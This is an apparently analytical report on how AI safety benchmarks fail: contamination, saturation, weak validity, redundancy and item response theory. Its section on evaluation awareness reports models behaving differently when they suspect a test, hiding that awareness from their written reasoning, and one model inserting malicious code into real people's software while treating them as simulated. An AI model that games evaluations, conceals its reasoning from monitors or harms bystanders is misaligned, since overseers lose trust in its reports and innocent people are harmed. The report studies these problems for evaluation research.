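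### When is it cheating to train on a safety test?

Contamination is harder to define for safety tests than for mathematics tests, because developers deliberately train models on harmful requests. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for phishing emails and then tests it on phishing, the overlap in subject is intended. The overlap becomes contamination when the training data include the test's own prompts.

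*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a careful way to avoid testing a model on its training data. The researchers wrapped harmful requests from HarmBench in several kinds of jailbreak and kept the cases in which a model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. This gave them between 830 and 1,330 training examples, depending on the model. They then measured the attack success rate on two other datasets, ClearHarm and WildguardTest.

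Safety benchmarks borrow many prompts from each other, so testing on a different dataset from the one used in training doesn't always prevent contamination. According to *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), 45 per cent of the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench come from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. A developer who trained on HarmBench and tested on JailbreakBench would therefore be testing partly on the training data. WildJailbreak's test prompts come from a synthetic collection of 262,000 examples, and a model trained on the rest of the collection may learn patterns specific to the program that generated it.

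Checks for exact copies catch only the most obvious overlap. *HARC* (2026), which presents a safety training method, reports that one of its comparison datasets overlaps with the test prompts in topic but not in exact wording. Many papers provide less than this, but a check for exact wording would still miss a test prompt with a few words changed. There is also no agreed point at which a similar prompt becomes a copy.

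The clearest measured case involves an attack detector rather than a chatbot. *GuardNet* (2026) tested protectai-v2, a widely used detector, on a benchmark that overlaps with public data. The detector had a perfect F1 score of 1.000, meaning it caught every attack and raised no false alarms. On 200 unseen prompts from JailbreakBench, its F1 score was 0.000, meaning it caught none of the harmful ones.

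Memorisation may not account for the whole collapse. JailbreakBench includes plain requests, such as one asking how to tamper with voting machines, and a detector built to spot tricks might reasonably let those through. *GuardNet* also presents a rival detector, whose own near-perfect result came from a test with some leakage. It scored an AUC of 0.747 on the unseen prompts, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

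Good measurements for chat models are harder to find. Someone would need to train two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training data included a benchmark's prompts, then test both on those prompts and on new ones. Developers could do this far more easily than outsiders, who rarely know what a model was trained on.

Most popular jailbreak tests remain easy to train on. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, notes that the most widely used ones publish both their prompts and their judges. Exceptions include JBDistill, which generates new prompts to resist contamination, and SORRY-Bench, which restricts access to its data and releases them in numbered versions. Keeping jailbreak prompts private also avoids giving attackers a list of successful attacks, an advantage that doesn't apply to mathematics problems.

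### Models that suspect a test

A model can also spoil a test it has never seen if it recognises that it is being tested. 凤凰网 reports that when AISI examined Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96 per cent of runs that it might be under evaluation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes research in which Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching their US counterparts within a few months.

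In its own audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice. It found such signs in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gave little idea of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

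Models may behave better when they know someone is watching. peralice found an example in a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but the difference between the two models is large.

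OpenAI researchers found an effect in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Giving it the correct purpose shifted its success rate in one direction, and giving it a false purpose shifted the rate in the other.

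These findings are compatible. peralice's sentence revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, so Fable 5.2 had a hint about the test's purpose as well as knowing it was a test. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly could do worse than in real use. For example, it might assume the test measures persistence and push past a restriction it would otherwise respect. Test recognition can therefore bias a safety score either way, so a researcher can't correct for it just by lowering every good score.

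Sometimes a model wrongly believes that its situation is simulated. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software belonging to real people uninvolved in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from better training or better recognition of the test.

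Researchers often look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested, but this reasoning is becoming a less reliable source. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80 per cent of evaluations, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but mentioned its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Recent models are better at leaving a given subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

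A new benchmark of the same kind won't solve this problem. If a model recognises artificial situations in general, it will probably recognise the replacement on its first use. More realistic tests may help, and so may observing models in actual use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents fixed tests as one of three methods. The other two are monitoring during training and deployment, and audits by people or systems that search for failures.

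### Hacking tests that models have outgrown

The strongest case for replacing old tests comes from hacking. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports that many older benchmarks set narrow puzzles, such as a scripted challenge or a search for known bugs, which models like Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 now solve easily. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 his team regarded these tests as "totally saturated". His company sells attack testing, and the article gives no scores, so "every" may be an exaggeration. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 warns more generally that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months.

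Saturation means something different for a hacking benchmark than for a refusal test. Developers run hacking benchmarks largely to find out whether a model is too weak to do serious damage, so a low score on a good test is somewhat reassuring. Once models reach the top score, the test can't distinguish one that can only solve classroom exercises from one that can break into a bank. It then no longer helps anyone decide what safeguards a new model needs, unless harder tasks are added.

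### How much of the turnover can wear explain?

Replacing worn-out tests probably accounts for a minority of new safety benchmarks. The SafetyPrompts catalogue lists 144 datasets, 102 of which were released in 2023 and 2024. At most 35 of the 144 appeared in the developers' release documents or popular test suites that the catalogue's compilers checked. If these saturated at the same rate as the 60 benchmarks in Akhtar's study, about 17 would need replacing. Even if all 35 had worn out and each had prompted one replacement, that would explain only about a third of the 102 newer datasets.

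This rough estimate could be too low, because several teams may set out to replace the same famous test, and academics may have worn out datasets that no company reported using. But it also assumes that the rate for ability tests applies to safety tests, which is doubtful. TruthfulQA, the safety dataset that developers reported most often in 2024, had an index of 0.55 in Akhtar's study, below the threshold for saturation.

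The safety datasets that developers reused most in mid-2024 still dated from 2020 to 2022, which also fits poorly with the idea that wear drives the turnover. Developers do sometimes replace a worn-out benchmark, as OpenAI did with its in-house test of harmful requests. Nobody seems to have counted how many benchmarks researchers dropped before saturation, but a dataset that hardly anyone runs after its release has had little chance to wear out.

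Saturation and contamination are better reasons to write new test items than to create new benchmarks. The original team could write fresh prompts to address contamination, or harder ones to address saturation, and release them as a new version with the same scoring rule. A separate benchmark makes more sense when the old format can't test the behaviour in question, as when researchers moved from testing models on single prompts to testing agents.

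## Do safety benchmarks measure what they claim to measure?

For most safety benchmarks, nobody has gathered enough evidence to tell whether they measure what they claim to. Even if a benchmark is new, uncontaminated and far from saturated, its score may not support the conclusion people draw from it. Only about half of the 445 language model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity. The 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed mostly report how often a model fails, but not how much each failure matters.

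### What a validity argument needs

An argument that a benchmark is valid needs a definition of the quality being measured, tasks that represent that quality, sound scoring, and a claim no broader than the evidence supports. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a set of 5,694 risky requests, meets some of these requirements better than others.

The benchmark defines risk with unusual precision. Its 314 categories come from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, so anyone can look up why a request counts as risky. But this amounts to defining safety as refusing what regulators and companies restrict, which isn't quite the same as preventing harm. In one prompt, a bank's AI assistant has to decide whether a customer qualifies for a $50,000 loan, given his credit score, income and level of debt, and a model gets full marks only if it refuses.

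A language model drafted the prompts and people revised them, typically two or three times. The makers wanted the risky intention behind each prompt to be obvious to a human reader. That makes the answers easier to score, but people who want help with a crime have good reason to hide their intention, so the prompts may not represent their requests well.

Another model, GPT-4o, gives each answer 1 for a refusal, 0 for detailed help, and 0.5 for an ambiguous or evasive answer. Its agreement with human judges had a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An earlier method that used the same judging instructions for every category had reached 0.69. This is good evidence that GPT-4o applies the scoring rules as people would, though it doesn't show that the rules are the right ones.

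The benchmark's makers treat a higher refusal rate as closer alignment with safety guidelines, though they accept that refusing everything may not be ideal. Anthropic's Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20 per cent of the requests for advice in regulated fields such as medicine and law. That result supports the claim that the models often gave the kind of advice Anthropic's policy restricts, but it doesn't show that the advice was bad. Researchers would have to examine the advice and what people did with it to show that a model with a higher refusal rate is safer for patients.

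Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives a similar example from biology. A model may find errors that researchers have planted in a published laboratory protocol, but this is not direct evidence that it can help someone work out why a real experiment failed. Even if the test is well designed and the result is correct, the broader claim needs its own evidence.

### How often do benchmark papers make the argument?

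Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers read 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. The reviewers recorded what each paper provided:

| Provided in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of the quality measured | 78.2% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with results on similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
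| A human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The lack of statistics is the easiest of these gaps to fix, and it affects even simple comparisons. Suppose one model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and another refuses 94. The difference is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance, but a table without error margins would make the second model look safer.

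The 53.4 per cent figure is probably too high, because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Evidence from outside the benchmark was much rarer. Only 23 papers compared their results with those from a more realistic setting, though reviewers judged another 119 benchmarks to be realistic already.

About half of the benchmarks measured something that has no widely agreed definition. The reviewers found this especially common among alignment benchmarks, and gave harmlessness as an example. They judged a paper's claims to be consistent with the scope of its own definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18. Authors therefore rarely claimed more than their definitions covered, though this is easy to avoid when a definition is vague.

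The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) describes the review as covering both capability and safety tests. The category closest to safety in the results is alignment, which makes up 8.1 per cent of the benchmarks, or about 36. The percentages in the table are for all 445 benchmarks, so safety benchmarks could be better or worse than average. The review also leaves out benchmarks that never appeared at a conference, including AdvBench, one of the most cited in the field.

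A second person reviewed 46 of the papers, and agreement between reviewers averaged a kappa of 0.524 across 30 questions. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76 per cent of the time. The difference between 16 and 53 per cent is too large for inconsistent reviewing to explain, but a difference of a few percentage points would mean little.

### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

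Yu and colleagues looked only at safety benchmarks. They divided the benchmarks among themselves, and a second member of the team checked each one. They regard the exact counts as indicating trends.

| Finding | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge some uncertainty | 198 | 94% |
| Test only known risks, with preset triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates | 166 | 79% |
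| Test isolated, single exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Base definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| Grade the severity of failures | 36 | 17% |
| Justify those grades | 14 | 7% |

Almost every paper acknowledges uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer. When researchers try to reduce it, they mostly check whether the judges are reliable, and do much less to find out how far the results apply to real use.

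Safety benchmarks concentrate on known risks because their makers can only write prompts for dangers they have thought of. A fixed list of prompts works well for checking whether an old fault has returned, but it can't show that a model has no unknown faults, which is the reassurance people often want from a safety score.

Testing models with isolated prompts is a more avoidable weakness. BBQ, a social bias test that Anthropic still reports, has an item in which a doctor mentions two patients, one slim and one obese, and the model has to say which has had healthy habits recently. Yu and colleagues object that this is very different from a real medical conversation, in which the model would have clinical details to reason about. The item can still catch a model that relies on a stereotype, but a good result is weak evidence about how the model treats obese patients who ask for medical help.

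A pass or fail rate gives every failure the same weight, so a crude joke counts as much as instructions for making a poison. Grading severity avoids this, but which of two models ranks as safer can then depend on the weights. Yu and colleagues asked experts to weight four levels of severity for their own trial benchmark, and the resulting weights were 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Suppose model A has ten failures at the lowest level above zero and model B has two at the highest. With the experts' weights, A scores 1 and B scores 2, so B is worse. Equally spaced weights (0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1) would raise A's score to 3.3 and leave B's at 2, making A worse. Readers therefore need to know why a benchmark uses its weights, but only 14 of the 36 benchmarks with severity grades explain them.

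### From a refusal rate to an estimate of exposure

Yu and colleagues also correct refusal rates for how often people make each kind of request, as in their estimates for Claude 3 Haiku. The formula is:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that are of that kind

They took refusal rates from AIR-Bench and a public leaderboard, and request frequencies from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million public chatbot conversations published with users' consent. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5.93 per cent of the material as sexual and 0.79 per cent as violent. A model that refused 90 per cent of each kind of request would answer about 5,930 sexual requests and 790 violent ones per million queries.

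The table applies the formula to two models from 2024, with frequencies and exposure given per million queries.

| Kind of request | Frequency | Claude 3 Opus: refused | Claude 3 Opus: exposure | Llama 3 8B: refused | Llama 3 8B: exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 500 | 97.8% | 11 | 90.0% | 50 |
| Hate | 1,400 | 91.0% | 126 | 82.2% | 249 |
| Violence and extremism | 7,900 | 82.8% | 1,359 | 79.3% | 1,635 |
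| Sexual content | 59,300 | 68.8% | 18,502 | 80.2% | 11,741 |
| **Sum** | | | **about 20,000** | | **about 13,700** |

In the current version of the paper, the estimates for violence and sexual content match the formula for all 20 models. For Claude 3 Opus, they are 1.36 × 10⁻³ and 1.85 × 10⁻² per query.

Yu and colleagues say that the correction preserves the ranking of models, which is true within each category but not for the total across categories. Claude 3 Opus has a higher overall refusal rate than Llama 3 8B (84.4 per cent to 70.9) and refuses more often in three of the four categories. Its total exposure is still almost 50 per cent higher, because it refuses fewer of the sexual requests, which are by far the most common.

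This total is a poor guide to harm. It gives an erotic story written for an adult who asked for one the same weight as instructions for suicide. The formula also counts evasive answers as exposure, because AIR-Bench's refusal rate includes only answers with full marks. Some flagged messages may not be dangerous requests at all. For example, someone who writes about having hurt themselves may trigger the self-harm flag, and a flat refusal could be one of the worst replies.

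The frequencies are uncertain too. *WildChat* also gives figures for ShareGPT, another collection of conversations, in which the same tool flagged only 0.08 per cent as sexual and 0.06 per cent as violent. At those rates, a model that refused 90 per cent of both would answer 80 sexual requests and 60 violent ones per million. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that such data are biased, but argue that even rough frequencies can fundamentally change how people interpret a benchmark. But the large gap between sexual and violent content nearly disappears when the frequencies come from ShareGPT. ShareGPT probably understates sexual requests, because people chose which conversations to make public, but neither collection is a random sample of what people ask chatbots.

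The team's trial benchmark, which tests how models respond to US teenagers with mental health problems, also accounts for severity and the number of users. On suicide attempts that resulted in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of the standard for a good answer 12.5 per cent of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The difference comes from popularity. The team assumed that ChatGPT reaches 59 per cent of teenagers and Claude 3 per cent, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol about 20 times as many of these conversations. The published figures imply that the burden per conversation is roughly 50 per cent higher for Claude Sonnet 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol. A health agency deciding which company to approach first would want the total, but the total could easily mislead a parent choosing a chatbot, who would want the figure per conversation.

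To estimate actual losses, Yu and colleagues work through a copyright example for a platform with 1,000 daily users:

1. The platform receives about 3.65 million queries a year, of which about 1 per cent, or 36,500, are jailbreak attempts.
2. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6 per cent of copyright jailbreaks in HarmBench, which would mean about 219 infringing answers.
3. If 0.2 per cent of these led to legal action, there would be about 0.44 cases a year.
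4. At a typical award of $31,591, the expected cost is about $14,000, which the team rounds to the nearest power of ten, $10,000.

Nearly one lawsuit every two years seems far too many for such a small platform. The 0.2 per cent is the ratio of copyright lawsuits to takedown notices, so it applies only to infringements that somebody has already noticed, and copyright holders rarely see private chats. On the other hand, the typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the few enormous awards. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread that the team reports, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher. The team offers the calculation only as an illustration, but it shows that little of the answer comes from the benchmark, which supplies one of the five numbers.

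### The same label on different measurements

Benchmark scores with the same name may measure different quantities. The three conflicting "safety scores" in Solanke's catalogue are one example. Another is "accuracy", which can mean the share of prompts that a moderation tool classifies correctly, the share of factual questions that a model answers correctly, or the share of cases in which it follows a rule.

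Refusal rates are especially easy to misread because a high one counts in a model's favour on AIR-Bench but against it on OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse safe requests. T3 rewards a model for declining when it lacks the information to answer, while MedSafetyBench tests whether answers comply with professional ethics.

Benchmarks also calculate attack success rates differently. Some count every successful jailbreak, while others count repeated uses of the same strategy only once or grade the severity of the answer. "Defense robustness", which Solanke groups with these rates, measures how much a defence reduces a model's vulnerability. A ranking that treated all these figures as the same measure could be meaningless.

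The choice of score can also change the conclusion drawn from a test. NESSiE pairs cases in which a model should withhold information with cases in which it should provide it. If a model withholds correctly in 90 of 100 pairs and provides correctly in 90, it could do both in anywhere from 80 to 90 pairs. A model that refuses everything would have a perfect safety score but get no pair fully right. NESSiE reports scores for withholding, providing and doing both, but all three come from the same answers and keyword matching, so they are not independent evidence.

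Scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ between sources, even when they carry the same label. *AIR-Bench 2024* reports an average refusal rate of 15 per cent for DBRX Instruct, while a table that Yu and colleagues compiled from the benchmark and its leaderboard gives 25.3 per cent. The two figures might average the categories differently. DBRX ranks last with either figure, but the gap between the two is larger than many differences between models.

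The frequency of such conflicts is unknown. Solanke chose examples by hand and acknowledges that a systematic count would strengthen the case. Still, the examples show that a shared label doesn't guarantee comparable scores.

### Who checks a benchmark after publication?

The best-known check of a published benchmark examined *Humanity's Last Exam*, which tests ability rather than safety. Its organisers kept only questions that leading models failed, 2,500 in all (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed errors when it tried its agent on the biology and chemistry questions. It then had experts and AI tools review those answers, and estimated that about 29 per cent were wrong (± 3.7 percentage points).

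The reviewers who approved the questions could easily have missed these errors. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and models correctly answer 80 per cent of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 flawed ones, because a model that gives the true answer to a flawed question is marked wrong. The share of flawed questions rises from 5 to 21 per cent. If the models answered 90 per cent of the sound questions correctly, it would rise to 34 per cent, so the problem gets worse as models improve.

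A team that keeps only successful jailbreaks for a benchmark has the same problem. Suppose it tries 1,000 prompts and 50 work. The best judge in Mu's comparison wrongly flagged 3.9 per cent of failed attempts as successful, which here would be about 37 prompts. Even if the judge caught all 50 real successes, 37 of the 87 prompts in the benchmark (43 per cent) would not work.

The exam's organisers carried out another review after FutureHouse's audit. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with about 18 per cent of the answers in a health-focused subset, and with 25 per cent when a single dissenting expert was enough to count. The second figure is close to FutureHouse's, so much of the dispute seems to be about how much disagreement makes an answer wrong.

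Developers kept using the exam after the audit. Most of the mentions that Baack and colleagues counted came after it. The University of Sydney (2026) reports that *Nature* published the study behind the exam in January 2026. MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, was still the tenth most popular benchmark in 2025, despite known errors in its answers.

Continuing to use the exam may have been reasonable. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18 per cent of the questions. If 29 per cent of those have wrong answers and the other subjects have none, about 5 per cent of the exam is flawed. That would make little difference to the ranking of models scoring 20 and 40 per cent, but it could decide the ranking of two models scoring above 90. The errors matter at any score if a company wants to know how good its model is at chemistry. FutureHouse released a smaller, checked set of questions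 that would suit this purpose better.

Outside researchers have checked safety benchmarks too, but mostly as a by-product of other work. Chouldechova and colleagues, for example, reread 160 prompts while studying how to compare jailbreaks. Disagreements over harm are also harder to settle than those in chemistry, where a chemist can often show that an answer is wrong by citing an experiment. Two reviewers who disagree about whether tips on dating apps are harmful may both have read the prompt correctly.

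### What an imperfect test can still reveal

A benchmark can expose a dangerous failure without representing all misuse. A convincing phishing email written in response to an unrealistic prompt still shows that the model can write one, and gives its developer something to fix. The prompt and answer still need checking, because the judge may have made a mistake or the request may have been harmless. Confirming such a failure takes much less evidence than estimating how often the model would help real criminals. Batalis likewise argues that stating clearly what an evaluation establishes makes its results more useful and is not a criticism of the evaluation.

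Passing a safety benchmark is much weaker evidence than failing one. *Intent Laundering* suggests that a model that refuses every prompt on a list might still answer the same requests when they are reworded. An imperfect benchmark is therefore more useful to a developer looking for faults than to one who wants to announce that a model is safe.

Imperfect tests can also reveal changes in a model's behaviour, as long as the prompts and the judge stay the same. *AIR-Bench 2024* compared four versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on categories that OpenAI's own policies restrict. The average refusal rate fell from above 60 per cent in the older versions to below 40 per cent in the newest.

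The lower refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the newer model was more dangerous or just less inclined to refuse reasonable requests. Researchers could check by running XSTest's harmless prompts on the same versions and having people read a sample of the answers that replaced refusals. The drop would be a safety problem if most of those answers gave real help with something harmful, and much less of a concern if most were evasive or harmless.

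## Does a new safety benchmark measure anything new?

A new list of harmful requests will probably rank models much as older lists do, but safety benchmarks in general are far from interchangeable. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of requests that models should refuse, give similar rankings, while the rankings from some well-known safety tests for agents hardly agree.

To detect redundancy, researchers run many models on many benchmarks and check whether the results move together. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (2025), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, gives a formula for this:

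redundancy of benchmark i = [1/(l − 1)] × Σ corr(Kᵢ, Kⱼ), summed over every other benchmark j

Here l is the number of benchmarks in the group, Kᵢ is the order in which benchmark i ranks the models, and corr is the correlation between two rankings, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The result is a benchmark's average agreement with the others. If it is close to 1, the benchmark adds little to what the others show about how the models rank.

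### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety benchmark can also duplicate tests of ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this in 26 chat models. Their title refers to presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the models' scores on 12 ability tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and put them on a common scale.
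2. They found the weighted sum of those scores on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It captured 70.8 per cent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety score, with higher always meaning safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
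|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench with GCG attacks | Resisting jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
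| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. The math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American school exams, correlate at about 0.82. Ren's team treated correlations below 0.40 as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability.

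That share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. The team included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because researchers use it in experiments on supervising very capable models, but few people would otherwise call it a safety test. Some of the lower correlations are also imprecise. With 26 independent models, a correlation of 0.29 would have a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.6, and the real interval is probably wider because models from the same family are not independent.

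Ren and colleagues did not count WMDP as prone to safetywashing, because more capable models score worse on it. But its scores are at least as predictable from capability as ETHICS scores are. So a benchmark can be hard to misuse in advertising and still provide little new information about ordinary models.

The capability score may largely reflect model size. TruthfulQA scores correlated at 0.83 with the computing power used in training, slightly more than with the capability score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* warns that statistical models of this kind often extract a stand-in for model size. It proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which size affects a model's abilities, which in turn affect its scores, with some measurement error. This model fitted the data better than a standard factor model and predicted scores on unseen tasks better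 than a method based on scaling laws. The data came from ability tests, so it is unknown whether the approach would work as well for safety.

Later work on agents suggests a weaker link between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents tend to take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the least safe.

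How closely a safety benchmark tracks general capability can also depend on which score is used. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated with MMLU at 0.71, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16. R-Judge's main score, F1, has another weakness, because a program that always answers "unsafe" would get 0.69 and outscore five of the 21 models tested.

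### Item response theory

Comparing total scores treats every prompt as equally informative. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, instead estimates how hard each item is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Its usual form for safety benchmarks is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, and b and a are the item's difficulty and discrimination. "Ability" means a tendency to give the answers the benchmark rewards, which on a refusal test is a tendency to refuse. A computer estimates all three together from a table of which models passed which items.

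Suppose an invented prompt has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. A model with an ability of 2 would pass it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88 per cent. The table compares this prompt with a less discriminating one of the same difficulty.

| Model's ability | Chance of passing, a = 2 | Chance of passing, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% |

An item gives a²P(1 − P) of information about a model's ability, where a is how sharply the item separates models of different ability and P is the model's probability of passing. For a model with an ability of 1, the sharper prompt gives 1.0 and the weaker one gives 0.0625, so it would take 16 weaker prompts to replace one sharper prompt. For a much safer model, with an ability of 4, even the sharper prompt gives only about 0.01, because the model is almost certain to pass.

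### Three factors in eight benchmarks

The largest application of this method to safety so far is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), by two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute. They collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 items across eight benchmarks, and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. They then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete results, to look for a few underlying qualities that would explain why the abilities correlate across benchmarks.

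One factor explained 47 per cent of the variation between models, two explained 69 per cent and three explained 77 per cent. The researchers chose three, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

| Benchmark | Intended target | Judge | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
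| AHB | Refusing harmful requests in unusual styles | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase matching | Contextual harm |
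| Health-ORSC | Handling risky health questions | Phrase matching | Contextual harm |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are the clearest case of duplication, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The redundancy formula would understate this overlap because positive and negative correlations cancel out. HarmBench's average correlation with the other two benchmarks is only about 0.1, although either one predicts its ranking fairly well. Using absolute values raises the average to about 0.8.

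The same pattern affects combined safety scores. Five of the eight benchmarks mainly reward refusing harmful requests and only one mainly rewards answering harmless ones, so a model could raise its average by refusing more requests of every kind.

The evidence that there are three factors is weaker than the evidence that there is more than one. When the team analysed all the items together, two factors fit best by one standard criterion. The groups in the table also closely match how the answers are judged. Language models judge all four refusal benchmarks, and phrase matching is used for both benchmarks in the contextual harm group. The group names fit some benchmarks poorly, since AdvBench's prompts are mostly blunt requests with little context and Do-Not-Answer does not test truthfulness. The factors may therefore partly reflect how researchers score the answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues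 say that the names summarise statistical patterns and are not necessarily validated constructs.

To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the judge, researchers have to score the answers to each set of prompts with every judge. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) did this with five benchmarks and their five scoring methods. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but the ranks of fine-tuned models changed substantially. Nobody has yet done the same for the eight benchmarks in the table.

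### Safety tests that partly measure something else

An analysis can find a reasoning factor only if its data include a measure of reasoning. *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, includes six reasoning benchmarks alongside ten safety benchmarks. It applies a version of item response theory with several abilities to 100 models and more than 34,000 questions. The method found two main dimensions without benchmark labels, which the institute identifies as safety and general reasoning.

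BBQ, the social bias test, aligned much more with reasoning than with safety. To answer one of its questions, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, a model has to keep track of who did what as well as avoid a stereotype about age. Ren's team had found something similar in 2024. Scores correlated with capability at 0.77 on BBQ questions that contained enough information to answer them, but at −0.37 on ambiguous questions, where the right answer was that nobody could tell.

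Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about BBQ in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Across 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Three analyses using different methods now support this conclusion, making it one of the better-supported findings about any safety benchmark. The finding matters in practice because, according to Desai's team, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

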